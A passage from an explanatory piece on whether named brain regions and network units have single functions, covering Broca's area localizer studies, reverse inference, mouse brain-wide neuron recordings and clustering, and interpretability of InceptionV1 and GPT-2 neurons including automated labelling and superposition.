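| Language, area 44 | 0.32* | 0.00 | −0.15 | 0.28* | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.28* |
| General, area 45 | 0.38* | 0.49* | 0.46* | 0.11 | 0.24* | 0.49* | 0.40* |
| General, area 44 | 0.35* | 0.22* | 0.27* | 0.32* | 0.31* | 0.40* | 0.33* |

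The general voxels responded more to the harder version of nearly every task. They belong to the multiple-demand system, which later researchers located more precisely with the 2016 map. The language voxels in area 45 did not respond to difficulty in any of the six tasks. At least 90% of participants had each kind of tissue, and the layout was similar from person to person, with general tissue surrounding the language patch. Both kinds crossed the border between areas 44 and 45, so Brodmann's line does not separate them.

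"Language-selective" describes the language voxels in area 44 less accurately than it describes the patch in area 45. The Stroop task and the memory task with digits raised the response of the area 44 voxels by 0.28, almost as much as sentences did, possibly because both tasks involve words or the names of numbers.

The design also cannot identify voxels that serve both functions. Its two localizers are the same comparison in opposite directions, so no voxel can pass both. If the meaning of sentences raises a voxel's signal by 0.3 and the extra effort of remembering non-words also raises it by 0.3, the two effects cancel and the voxel enters neither group. The study shows that Broca's area contains two distinct kinds of tissue, but it cannot show how much of the area is a mixture or whether the neurons inside a language voxel are all alike.

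### Why averaging hid the difference

Most earlier studies aligned participants' brains to a standard brain and averaged the signal at each point. The patches are small and, like area 55b, vary in position, so the same point can fall in different tissue in different people.

Suppose a point falls in the language patch in six people out of ten and in general tissue in the other four. Language tissue responds to sentences with a value of 1 and to hard arithmetic with 0, and general tissue does the reverse. The group average at that point is 0.6 for sentences and 0.4 for arithmetic. A researcher who sees only the average will conclude that this piece of cortex handles both, which is false of all ten people. Adding participants makes the average more precise but does not correct this error.

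Running a localizer in each person avoids this problem. The researcher marks out a broad zone where most people respond to language, then keeps only the voxels inside it that respond to language in the person being studied. The name then refers to those voxels, whose coordinates can differ between people. In their 2024 review, Fedorenko and colleagues report that a person's language map differs visibly from other people's but is very stable, even across scans almost five years apart.

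Naming a region by localizer has two drawbacks. The region can only be found by scanning the person during the task, which rules out most stroke patients because few had such a scan before the stroke. The name is also only as reliable as the test behind it, though the sentence localizer has held up well. Comparing speech with the same speech played backwards, or clear speech with degraded speech, picks out much the same voxels. So does grouping voxels by how their activity fluctuates together at rest.

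### Is either one a natural kind?

Fedorenko told MIT News in 2012 that "perhaps we shouldn't even be talking about 'Broca's area'". *Broca's Area Is Not a Natural Kind* (Fedorenko and Blank, 2020) argues that the area contains parts of at least two systems, and that each part has more in common with distant regions of its own network than with the tissue beside it. A theory of what "Broca's area" does is therefore not about a single system, and two studies of the area can reach conflicting results without either being wrong. Fedorenko and Blank propose restating claims about the area as claims about the language network, the multiple-demand network or another component.

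Tremblay and Dick also want to retire the name, but would replace it with precise anatomical terms from a published atlas. That would make clear which tissue a study refers to, which a surgeon needs to know. It would not solve the problem Fedorenko and Blank raise, because "pars opercularis" also covers both kinds of tissue.

In their 2024 review, Fedorenko and colleagues still use the name "Broca's area", but for yet another patch that prepares speech movements in the same part of the frontal lobe. They report that this patch responds as strongly to meaningless syllables as to sentences, so they place it outside the language network. Their usage is closer to Broca's original claim about articulation, but it gives the name one more meaning.

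The same review argues that the language network, unlike Broca's area, is a natural kind, because its parts are strongly connected and it responds selectively to language. Its response to language is at least twice its response to any of the non-linguistic tasks compared, such as arithmetic, listening to music or looking at faces. People with damage mainly in the network lose language but can still do mathematics and reason about what others think. Sentences that produced a strong response in one area of the network also tended to do so in the others, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.77 across the 1,000 sentences people read.

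In *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) reject this conclusion. They call the localizer circular, since researchers define the network by its response to language and then report that it responds to language. They also argue that the network appears only because researchers average over many kinds of linguistic processing, each of which involves regions across the whole brain. They see the supposed language regions as hubs that coordinate this wider activity.

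The charge of circularity is mostly mistaken. A voxel that prefers sentences to non-words may or may not respond to music or arithmetic, so those tests could have shown that the network is not selective for language. The researchers also use separate data to choose the voxels and to measure them. Fedorenko (2025) answered the point about averaging by noting that the regions contain tens of voxels, and showed a single voxel that responded consistently to 500 sentences, though one voxel cannot settle how uniform the rest are.

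The objection is stronger when applied to the network's borders. Fedorenko's group has redrawn them, dropping a region in the angular gyrus because it responded to meaningful pictures as well as to language. More recently, the group relaxed the statistical threshold in scans of 772 people and found 17 more regions that respond to language, as Trafton reports in *The brain's language network is more extensive than previously thought*. Some of these are selective for language, but three in the cerebellum also respond to other tasks. The network clearly has a core that is selective for language, but how far it extends beyond that core depends partly on the threshold.

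The word "language" is also only approximately right. The core responds no more strongly to a connected passage than to a list of unrelated sentences, so it does not seem to handle the links between sentences, which are part of language too. Fedorenko and colleagues call the label "a convenient shorthand". Recordings from electrodes inside the brain have also shown that groups of neurons in the network differ in how much context affects them, from a single word to several. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that these groups still contribute jointly to language. That is a reasonable defence of treating the network as a unit, but it means that even a natural kind can have members that do different things.

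### From activity back to function

Researchers often use a region's name to interpret a scan. For example, they might find activity in Broca's area during a task about music and conclude that the participants were using language. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) calls this reverse inference. The usual experiment shows that the region becomes active when people use language. Inferring language use from the activity is not logically valid, because something else might have activated the region.

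It can still provide evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let L mean that a task involves language and A that the region is active. Then

P(L | A) = P(A | L) × P(L) / [P(A | L) × P(L) + P(A | not L) × P(not L)]

P(L) is the probability of language before anyone looks at the scan, and P(L | A) is the probability after the scan shows that the region is active. P(A | L) is how often language tasks activate the region, and P(A | not L) is how often other tasks do.

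Poldrack estimated the last two from BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 comparisons between experimental conditions. He counted how many of them showed activity in a cube 20 millimetres wide, centred roughly in area 44.

| | Language | Not language |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

Language comparisons activated the cube in 166 of 869 cases, or 19.1%, and the others in 199 of 2,353, or 8.5%. If language is as likely as not beforehand, then

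P(L | A) = (0.191 × 0.5) / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69

Activity in Broca's area should therefore raise a researcher's confidence only from 50% to 69%. The ratio of the two rates, 0.191/0.085, is about 2.3. This ratio is the Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence.

The starting value of 0.5 is generous for a task that was not designed to involve language, since only 27% of the comparisons in the database were about language. Starting from 27% gives 166 out of 365, or 45%, so most of the comparisons that showed activity in the cube were not about language.

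Part of the weakness comes from the size of the region. Poldrack repeated the calculation with cubes of different widths around the same point, and the Bayes factor fell from 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide to 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. The pars triangularis alone has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube. The 2012 finding probably explains the drop, since a large cube will contain both language tissue and general tissue, and the general tissue responds to almost any hard task.

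For a name to support a strong inference, other tasks must rarely activate the region. To reach a Bayes factor of 10, which would raise a probability of 50% to 91%, the non-language comparisons would have to activate the cube in 1.9% of cases (about 45 comparisons instead of 199) if the rate for language stayed the same. Researchers would have to test many non-language tasks to establish this, because more evidence that language activates the region doesn't show how often other tasks do.

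Poldrack wrote that experimenters cannot control a region's selectivity. That is true of fixed coordinates, but a localizer changes which voxels the region's name covers. Activity in a person's own language patch in area 45 should be much better evidence of language processing than activity somewhere in a 20-millimetre cube. The patch in area 44 would be less informative, because the Stroop task activates it nearly as much as sentences do. An exact Bayes factor can't be calculated from these results, because they measure the size of the response in a few tasks, not how often a patch becomes active across a wide range of tasks.

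The function in the name must also be specific enough to be worth inferring. BrainMap's language category includes spelling, speech sounds, meaning, speech and grammar, so even a researcher who could infer "language" with certainty would not know which of these was involved. More specific labels help only if the brain separates these functions by region in the same way. It apparently does not separate grammar from word meaning, since Fedorenko and colleagues find both in every part of the language network. If so, a researcher could not use the location of activity within the network to determine which of the two a person was using.

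## Single neurons across the mouse brain: do neighbours share a function?

Scans and strokes show what whole patches of Broca's area do, but not whether the neurons within a patch have similar functions. To find out, researchers have to record single neurons in many regions while the animals do the same task. The International Brain Laboratory, a research consortium, did this with 139 mice in 12 laboratories (Angelaki, Benson and colleagues, 2025, *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*).

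### Recording from 279 areas

In each trial, a visual stimulus appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to move the stimulus to the centre. The mouse received water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a two-second wait for a wrong one. The stimulus ranged from full contrast to invisible. It appeared on one side in 80% of trials for a block of about 50 trials, after which the more likely side switched without warning. Mice chose correctly in 81% of all trials and in 59% of the trials with an invisible stimulus, so they had learned to use the bias.

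The researchers inserted Neuropixels probes 699 times on a grid that covered one side of the brain. Each probe can record hundreds of neurons at once. Software sorted the recorded pulses into 621,733 sources. The researchers call all of these neurons in the paper's abstract, but some combine pulses from several neighbouring neurons. Strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, or 12% of the sources.

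The researchers identified each neuron's region by imaging the brain after the recordings, tracing the path of each probe and looking up the location in the Allen Common Coordinate Framework, a standard three-dimensional atlas of the mouse brain. They did not use the neurons' responses to assign regions, so the data can fairly test whether a region's name predicts what its neurons do. The recordings covered 279 of the atlas's areas. The main analyses used the 201 regions with at least 20 well-isolated neurons, which contained 62,857 neurons in all.

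### Testing neurons for one variable at a time

A neuron that responds to the mouse's choice can seem to respond to the stimulus, because a mouse that sees a stimulus on the left usually chooses left. Suppose a neuron fires 10 pulses before every left choice and none before a right choice. If the mouse chooses left in 80 of 100 trials with a stimulus on the left, and in 20 of 100 trials with one on the right, the neuron averages 8 pulses for left stimuli and 2 for right ones, even though its firing depends only on the choice. Among only the trials in which the mouse chose left, the average is 10 for both stimuli, and the apparent preference disappears.

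Angelaki and colleagues tested every neuron in this way, comparing trials that differed in only one variable. They used a version of the Mann–Whitney test, which pairs each trial in one group with each trial in the other and counts how often the first has more pulses. They shuffled the trials' labels many times to find how large a difference arises by chance. They counted a region as responsive if it had more significant neurons than false positives would explain.

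They also ran a decoding analysis, in which a program predicts a variable from the combined activity of a region's neurons. Decoding can detect signals that are too weak to see clearly in any single neuron. But it does not hold the other variables constant, so a region may seem to encode the stimulus when its neurons actually respond to the choice.

| Variable | Time window | Responsive regions out of 201, single-neuron test | Responsive regions out of 201, decoding |
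|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the stimulus | 100 milliseconds after it appears | 19 | 40 |
| Choice (left or right) | 100 milliseconds before the wheel moves | 120 | 172 |
| Feedback (reward or noise) | 200 milliseconds after it begins | 193 | 198 |

Only 0.5% of all neurons responded to the side of the stimulus, and 4% to the coming choice.

The stimulus results support the atlas names fairly well. The 19 regions include four areas of visual cortex and three parts of the visual thalamus, a relay between the eyes and the cortex. Responses developed first in these visual regions, after about 34 milliseconds in the main visual relay and 42 in primary visual cortex, compared with 100 to 120 in several midbrain and hindbrain regions. But the 19 also include an area of auditory cortex and parts of the hindbrain.

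Even in visual cortex, no more than about 10% of the neurons passed the test, though a neuron there was up to 20 times as likely to pass as one picked at random from all the recordings. Most neurons in visual cortex could still be visual. Each responds to only a small part of the visual field, and the researchers placed their probes on a grid without checking which part that was, so the stimulus may have missed most of the neurons they recorded.

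Signals about action were far more widespread. The strongest choice signals were in the hindbrain, midbrain and cerebellum, and many areas of the cortex had weaker ones. The researchers could decode the wheel's speed from 163 regions. In most regions, the activity of more than half the neurons also tracked at least one movement recorded on video, such as that of the nose or a paw. A response to movement is therefore very poor evidence that a neuron belongs to a region with "motor" in its name.

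The feedback result needs more caution, because mice lick when they receive water. During rewards, activity in many regions rose and fell about 10 times a second, in step with the licking. Angelaki and colleagues suspect that movement accounts for more of the feedback signal than reward does. The choice signals don't have this problem, since the researchers measured them before the wheel moved.

They conclude that no small set of brain systems produces this behaviour alone. The recordings cannot show that every region with a signal is necessary for the behaviour. In earlier experiments, silencing a region with decision signals sometimes made little difference to behaviour.

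### Looking for clusters of similar neurons

Testing one variable at a time does not show which variables combine in the same neuron. Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the same recordings to study these combinations in the cortex. Their preprint, *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, covered 13,733 neurons in 43 regions. According to the Association for Contextual Behavioral Science's *The Brain as a Network of Meaning*, *Nature* published the final version on 15 July 2026, with more than 14,000 neurons from about 180 sessions.

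For each neuron, the researchers fitted a model that predicts its activity from eight variables: block, stimulus side, stimulus contrast, choice, outcome, wheel velocity, whisker movement and licking. They summed each variable's weights over a trial, which gave each neuron a profile of eight numbers, or a point in eight-dimensional space. They left out neurons whose activity the model barely predicted.

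If a region contains distinct kinds of specialised neuron, its points should form separate clumps. Of the two groups of artificial units in the first section, group A would form four clumps, for faces, hands, cars and no preference, and group B would form one.

To look for clumps, Posani and colleagues used k-means, an algorithm that divides points into k clusters so that each point lies near the centre of its own cluster. They rated the result with the silhouette score, which in its usual form is

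s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here *a* is a neuron's mean distance to the others in its own cluster, and *b* is its mean distance to those in the nearest other cluster. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 4, the score is 0.75. A neuron midway between two clusters scores about 0.

The score alone is misleading, because k-means divides any set of points into clusters, even one without gaps. Points spread evenly along a line score about 0.6 when the algorithm cuts the line in the middle. The researchers therefore generated artificial neurons from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same centre, overall shape and number of points as the real data. They repeated this many times and calculated the z-score, which is how many standard deviations the real score lay above the average artificial score. A high z-score means that the region's clusters are more distinct than those k-means finds in a single cloud.

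In the preprint, only three areas passed this test: primary visual cortex, primary auditory cortex, and the upper-limb part of primary touch cortex. The z-score fell from sensory to cognitive regions along the cortical hierarchy, which orders areas by their connections (correlation −0.63). The correlation was almost the same (−0.62) when the researchers used the neurons' average responses in 16 conditions instead of the fitted profiles.

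Even in the areas that passed, the clusters did not match the areas' names very well. Removing one variable at a time showed which variables the clusters depended on. In primary visual cortex these were the block, whisker movement, contrast and choice, of which only contrast is a property of the picture. In primary auditory cortex they were reward and whisker movement. The clusters were also poorly separated.

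The negative results are weaker evidence than the positive ones. The test required at least 50 neurons with usable profiles in each region, so it covered fewer than 43 regions and excluded, for example, the secondary auditory areas. A region with few neurons could also contain groups too faint to detect. A single task can reveal only the specialised neurons it engages, so a task without faces could not reveal face-selective neurons.

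### Specialists, generalists and regions

The absence of clusters does not by itself establish the claim in the title of the university's press release, *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*. If every neuron in a region responded only to whisker movement, the region would form one clump and fail the test, although all its neurons would be specialists. The wide diversity of the neurons' profiles is better evidence for generalists. According to SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible* (2026), most neurons in the final study responded to changing combinations of sensory information, movement and decision-making. Stefano Fusi, one of the senior researchers, said in the press release that specialized neurons exist but are "the exceptions".

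When Posani and colleagues pooled neurons from somatomotor regions that had no clusters individually, the neurons formed clusters, with a z-score of about 7. Pooling all the unclustered cortical regions also produced clusters, but pooling only the prefrontal regions did not.

This is because regions can have different averages even if none contains distinct groups. Suppose that each neuron has two scores, one for touch and one for movement. The neurons of region P scatter around a touch score of 3 and a movement score of 1, those of region Q around 1 and 3, and each score typically varies by 0.5. Each region is a single cloud, but together they form two clouds whose centres are 2.8 apart, so the clustering test now succeeds.

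Real regions with stronger connections to each other also tended to have more similar average profiles, with a correlation of 0.45. The Zuckerman Institute, where much of the work took place, reports that the researchers could tell with surprising accuracy which group of regions a neuron came from based on its responses. Lorenzo Posani compares this to a map of voters' opinions, in which places lean clearly one way even though the people in them disagree.

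A region's name can therefore be informative even if its neurons are not all of one kind. "Touch" would correctly distinguish region P from region Q, but it would poorly describe a neuron in P with a touch score of 2.5 and a movement score of 2, and such neurons would not be rare.

### Why mixing variables is useful

Neurons that mix variables can support some tasks that simpler neurons cannot. Suppose an animal sees a circle or a square that is either red or black. It has to respond to a red circle or a black square, but not to a red square or a black circle. This rule is called exclusive-or, because the animal responds if the picture is red or square but not both.

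In the simplest model, the downstream neuron that makes the decision multiplies the activity of each of its input neurons by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and responds if the total exceeds a threshold. Neurons 1 and 2 in the table only add the variables. Neuron 1 fires 4 pulses for red plus 2 for a square, and neuron 2 fires 2 for red plus 4 for a square. Neuron 3 fires 6 pulses for a red square and none for anything else.

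| Picture | Respond? | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 2 − (2 × 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red circle | Yes | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Black square | Yes | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Red square | No | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |

(In the last heading, 1, 2 and 3 stand for the activity of the neurons, and neuron 3 has a weight of −2.)

With neurons 1 and 2 alone, the red square gets the highest total, so any threshold that lets the two correct pictures through also lets the red square through. No other weights would help. For any weights, red adds some amount p to the total and a square adds some amount q. Both p and q must exceed the threshold T, so p + q must be more than 2T. But p + q is the red square's total, which must be below T, and this is impossible because T must be above 0, the total for the black circle. Adding more neurons of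 the same type changes only p and q, so the contradiction remains. With neuron 3 added, a threshold of 3 solves the task.

Neurons 1 and 2 have linear mixed selectivity, while neuron 3's is nonlinear. The same calculation applies to artificial units, including polysemantic ones.

Two sets of conditions are linearly separable if some choice of weights and threshold puts every condition in one set above the threshold and every condition in the other below it. Posani and colleagues use this idea to measure how flexible a region is. They divide the conditions in half, train a linear classifier to distinguish the halves using the region's activity, and test it on new trials. The shattering dimensionality is the fraction of such divisions that the classifier can decode. Four pictures can be divided in half in three ways: red against black, squares against circles, and the exclusive-or rule. Neurons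 1 and 2 can support two of the three, so their shattering dimensionality is 0.67. Adding neuron 3 raises it to 1.

For the mice, the researchers formed 16 conditions from the side and contrast of the stimulus, the block and whisker movement. These can be split into two equal groups in 6,435 ways, so the researchers tested 200 splits chosen at random. A split counted as decodable if the classifier was right at least 65% of the time. In almost every region, including the primary sensory areas, the shattering dimensionality was about 0.9 or higher.

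Regions still differ in how informative they are. The researchers had first merged any conditions that a region's activity did not distinguish, which left one part of primary touch cortex with only five conditions, while the secondary motor cortex kept all 16. The near-maximal scores mean that a simple readout could group the conditions a region does distinguish in almost any way. The 65% threshold is also fairly lenient, since guessing gives 50%.

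Posani and colleagues also worked out how clusters restrict a region. If its neurons formed four groups of identical cells, the region would behave like four large neurons. They measure the number of dimensions that a region's activity occupies with the participation ratio (PR), which is 4 if activity varies equally along four independent directions and close to 1 if nearly all the variation lies along one. For M conditions and k clusters at random positions, with a spread of σ inside each cluster, the maximum is

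PRmax = M × K / (1 + M + K), where K = k(1 + σ²)²

With 16 conditions and four clusters, each made up of identical neurons, σ is 0, K is 4 and the maximum is 64/21, or about 3.0. If σ is 1, K rises to 16 and the maximum to 256/33, or about 7.8. Variety among the neurons within a cluster therefore adds dimensions even when the number of clusters stays the same. Consistent with this, regions with weaker clusters in the recordings had a higher participation ratio (correlation −0.75).

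More dimensions are not always better, since low-dimensional activity makes it easier to generalize to new situations. But some evidence suggests that animals use the extra dimensions. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* reports that in earlier work from Fusi's laboratory, dimensionality dropped when monkeys made mistakes in a memory task. This is a correlation, and a lapse of attention could cause both.

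### Evidence for specialized groups inside regions

Other experiments have found specialised neurons within a region. Besides neurons in visual cortex that prefer one direction of motion, The Transmitter cites reports from 2019 and 2021 of neurons in the rat prefrontal cortex that respond to confidence and reward when the animals make decisions. Posani and colleagues mention evidence of distinct groups of neurons in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, while another study found none in the posterior parietal cortex.

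Liam Paninski, another senior researcher on the project, argues that such studies typically used a single electrode, which can miss quieter neighbours with broader responses. This may explain some of the older findings, but it is less convincing for orbitofrontal cortex, because one of the studies that found groups there used the test on which Posani and colleagues based their own comparison with artificial neurons. Differences between the tasks may be a better explanation. Fusi accepts that neurons might respond differently in a more emotional, realistic situation, and the researchers plan to repeat the analysis with more complex tasks and other species.

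Posani and colleagues suggest that the cortex's many types of neuron, which differ in the genes they use, need not produce clusters, because the types may not correspond to distinct responses or may not be fully distinct themselves. They cite a study of visual cortex in which a neuron's position on a continuous scale of gene activity was related to how strongly the animal's behavioural state affected that neuron. If responses vary along a scale like this, a researcher who sorts the neurons into named types has to choose where to divide the scale.

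A study reported in Rediff's *Unlocking Brain's Flexibility* (August 2026) poses a more direct challenge. It found clusters of neurons in the prefrontal cortex that perform the same computation in different tasks. The clusters can store various kinds of information, such as a sensory input or a plan for an action. Posani and colleagues found no clusters in any prefrontal area, but the two results may be compatible. Posani and colleagues profiled neurons by which variables they follow in one task. A group that stores a picture during one task and a movement during another would have no fixed profile, so this method could easily miss it. "Visual" and "motor" would both be wrong names for such a group, but "storage", which names the operation, could be right.

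## Naming single units in artificial networks

Unlike researchers who record from mice, those who study artificial networks can test every unit on as many inputs as they like. One of the most thorough attempts to name single units this way was made on InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories such as dog breeds.

### Naming a unit after the images that excite it

The simplest way to name a unit is to run many photographs through the network, find the ones that excite the unit most and look for what they have in common. Another method, feature visualization, uses a program to adjust the pixels of an image until the unit's value is as high as possible. A photograph contains much that has no effect on the unit, but everything in the optimized image is there because it raised the unit's value. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used both methods on InceptionV1.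 They named detectors for curves and dog heads, and units that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse patterns on the other. They had not expected this last kind and were confused by it at first.

The images that most activate a neuron can suggest the wrong name for it. For neuron 379 in layer 3b, many of these images show clocks, but *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) argues that the neuron responds to curves of a certain orientation, which clocks happen to contain.

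Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for the name "curve detector". Images optimized to activate these neurons reliably contain curves, and so do the photographs that activate them most. The neurons respond to artificial drawings of curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron's response weakened as that of the neuron for the next orientation grew.

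The other three tests concern the weights, the numbers by which a network multiplies one unit's value before adding it to another's input. The weights into a curve detector combine simpler detectors that lie along the same curve. The units that receive its output detect shapes such as circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set all the weights of curve detectors by hand, and *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that these hand-set versions approximate the learned ones across a range of sizes and orientations.

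The neuron's weaker responses are harder to explain. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and unrelated images, without seeing how neuron 379 had responded to them. Images that drew strong responses reliably contained curves. But the neuron is active in 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and Cammarata could see no curve in many of the images that drew weak responses. When the researchers weighted each response by its size, since a strong response has more effect on later units, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output.

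"Curve Detectors" attributes the remaining mismatches between the neuron's responses and Cammarata's labels to noise and labelling errors. When the researchers checked which parts of an image had excited the neuron, they often found faint curves that Cammarata had missed. This explanation is plausible, but it uses the neuron's own behaviour to correct the labels that were meant to test it. The name "curve detector" also doesn't predict exact responses, because barely visible changes to a drawn curve can shift the neuron's activation by several standard deviations.

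### A unit for cats and cars

The polysemantic neuron for cats and cars mentioned earlier is neuron 55 in layer 4e of the same network. Its optimized images contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Such units make it harder to interpret the connections between neurons. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight links 25 pairs of meanings, which a researcher can't consider separately.

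Olah and colleagues found how one such mixture arises. Layer 4c contains a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, although it could have had a separate car detector. They called this superposition. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixture can't be a failure to tell them apart. They think superposition saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

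### Labels written by a language model

Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying single neurons, which isn't practical for large language models. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a smaller and older model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

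1. Run 50,000 pieces of text through GPT-2 XL and keep the 20 that excite the neuron most.
2. Show GPT-4 these texts, with the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word), and ask for a short explanation.
3. Give a simulator, also GPT-4, only the explanation and some text, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. This is the label's score.

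A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and 0 means they don't help predict it. The score is a correlation, so its square gives the share of the neuron's variation that the predictions account for: 64% for a score of 0.8 and about 2% for 0.15.

The researchers also devised a test of whether the label captures what the rest of the model receives from the neuron. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's output changed. They compared this with the change from replacing the activations with their average:

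ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated values) / (change with average value)

If the simulated values change the output by 0.02 and the average changes it by 0.08, the score is 0.75. This test takes a lot of computing, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

Most labels scored poorly. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, even though the test set included texts that strongly activated the neuron. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but that most of these neurons were "not very interesting".

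Bills and colleagues then searched layer 10 for directions across many neurons that were easier to describe. They alternated between writing a label for a direction and adjusting the direction to fit the label better. The average score rose to 0.718, higher than the scores of about 98.5% of single neurons. This shows that the layer contains directions that are easy to label, but because the procedure optimized the score itself, it doesn't show that the model uses them.

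Even an accurate label of this kind describes what excites a neuron, not what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might cause later layers to capitalize the next word, or it might help the network count sentences.

### What labels based on top examples miss

Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the best of these labels. They counted about 1,700 with a score of at least 0.8, or 0.6% of the total, and sampled 300. For each label, they collected sentences that fitted it and other sentences that excited the neuron. This let them measure two kinds of error:

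- Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that actually excite the neuron. It averaged 0.64.
- Recall is the share of inputs exciting the neuron that fit the label. It averaged 0.50.

A neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labeled as responding to the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists, responded to Einstein's name but not to Stephen Hawking's. Across the 300 labels, the original score correlated at only 0.1 with accuracy on the new test.

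The original scoring could easily miss such errors. Each label's score came from ten texts, five top examples and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but this can lower the score only if one of the random texts contains "2001". Otherwise, the label can get a perfect score. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

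EleutherAI, a research group, argues that scoring by simulation tends to favour labels that are too broad. Its example is a feature that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" covers every case that activates the feature, but also many that don't. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises studies that judge labels only on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, because they ignore its weaker activations and measure recall but not precision.

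Labels for neurons in models other than GPT-2 also score low. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports average scores of 0.16 for neurons that process images and 0.24 for neurons that process text. For the image neurons, labels based on randomly chosen examples scored almost as high, at 0.14.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. For most concepts, changing the neurons whose labels matched the concept worked no better than changing neurons at random. For numbers, choosing neurons by their labels worked better than chance, but much worse than choosing them by how well their activity tracked the relevant words. The researchers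 found no task in which changing one neuron had the predicted effect.

Some of the difficulty comes from vague wording. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to", and a label such as "pizza and related food items" might or might not include pasta. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) suggests that few neurons have a single correct description, since some are polysemantic and others respond to patterns that have no name.

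Neuroscientists can use the same technique on a voxel. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method by Singh, Hsu and colleagues in which a language model labels a voxel from the phrases that excite it most, then writes new text to fit the label. The label's score is the number of standard deviations by which the new text raises the voxel's response above its average. Voxel labels scored much lower than labels for features in the early layers of BERT, a language model, and about the same as labels for features in its middle layers.

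### Three features in two units

The geometry of superposition explains why a unit can be impossible to name even when the network represents every feature clearly. Suppose a network has two units and has to represent three features, say cats, cars and violins. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

cats = (1, 0), cars = (−1/2, √3/2), violins = (−1/2, −√3/2)

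The first number is the value of unit 1, and the second is the value of unit 2. The units can take negative values, as coordinates of the residual stream can. The table also shows the responses after rotating all three directions by 45 degrees.

| | Cats | Cars | Violins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| Unit 1, after the turn | 0.71 | −0.97 | 0.26 |
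| Unit 2, after the turn | 0.71 | 0.26 | −0.97 |

A researcher who looked only at top examples would call unit 1 a cat unit and unit 2 a car unit. Both names are poor, because unit 1 also changes its value for cars and violins, and unit 2 responds as strongly to violins as to cars, but in the negative direction. Neither unit would be named for violins. After the turn, both units have cats as their top example, while unit 1 also rises for violins and unit 2 for cars. The best names for the units have changed, but the angles between the features have not, so the network represents the features as well as it did before.

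A later layer can still recover each feature. It multiplies the value of each unit by the corresponding number in the feature's direction, adds the two products and replaces a negative result with 0. If the features have strengths a, b and c, the result for cats before this last step is

a − (b + c)/2

because each direction has a product of 1 with itself and of cos 120° = −1/2 with each of the others. The results for cars and violins follow the same pattern.

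| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cats recovered | Cars recovered | Violins recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Violins | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cats and cars | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers a feature perfectly when it is the only one present. When two features are present at equal strength, the network recovers both at half strength, but a feature less than half as strong as the other disappears. When all three are present at equal strength, the network recovers none of them. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is usually absent. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 95% of the inputs with any feature have exactly one. If each is present half the time, the figure falls to 43%.

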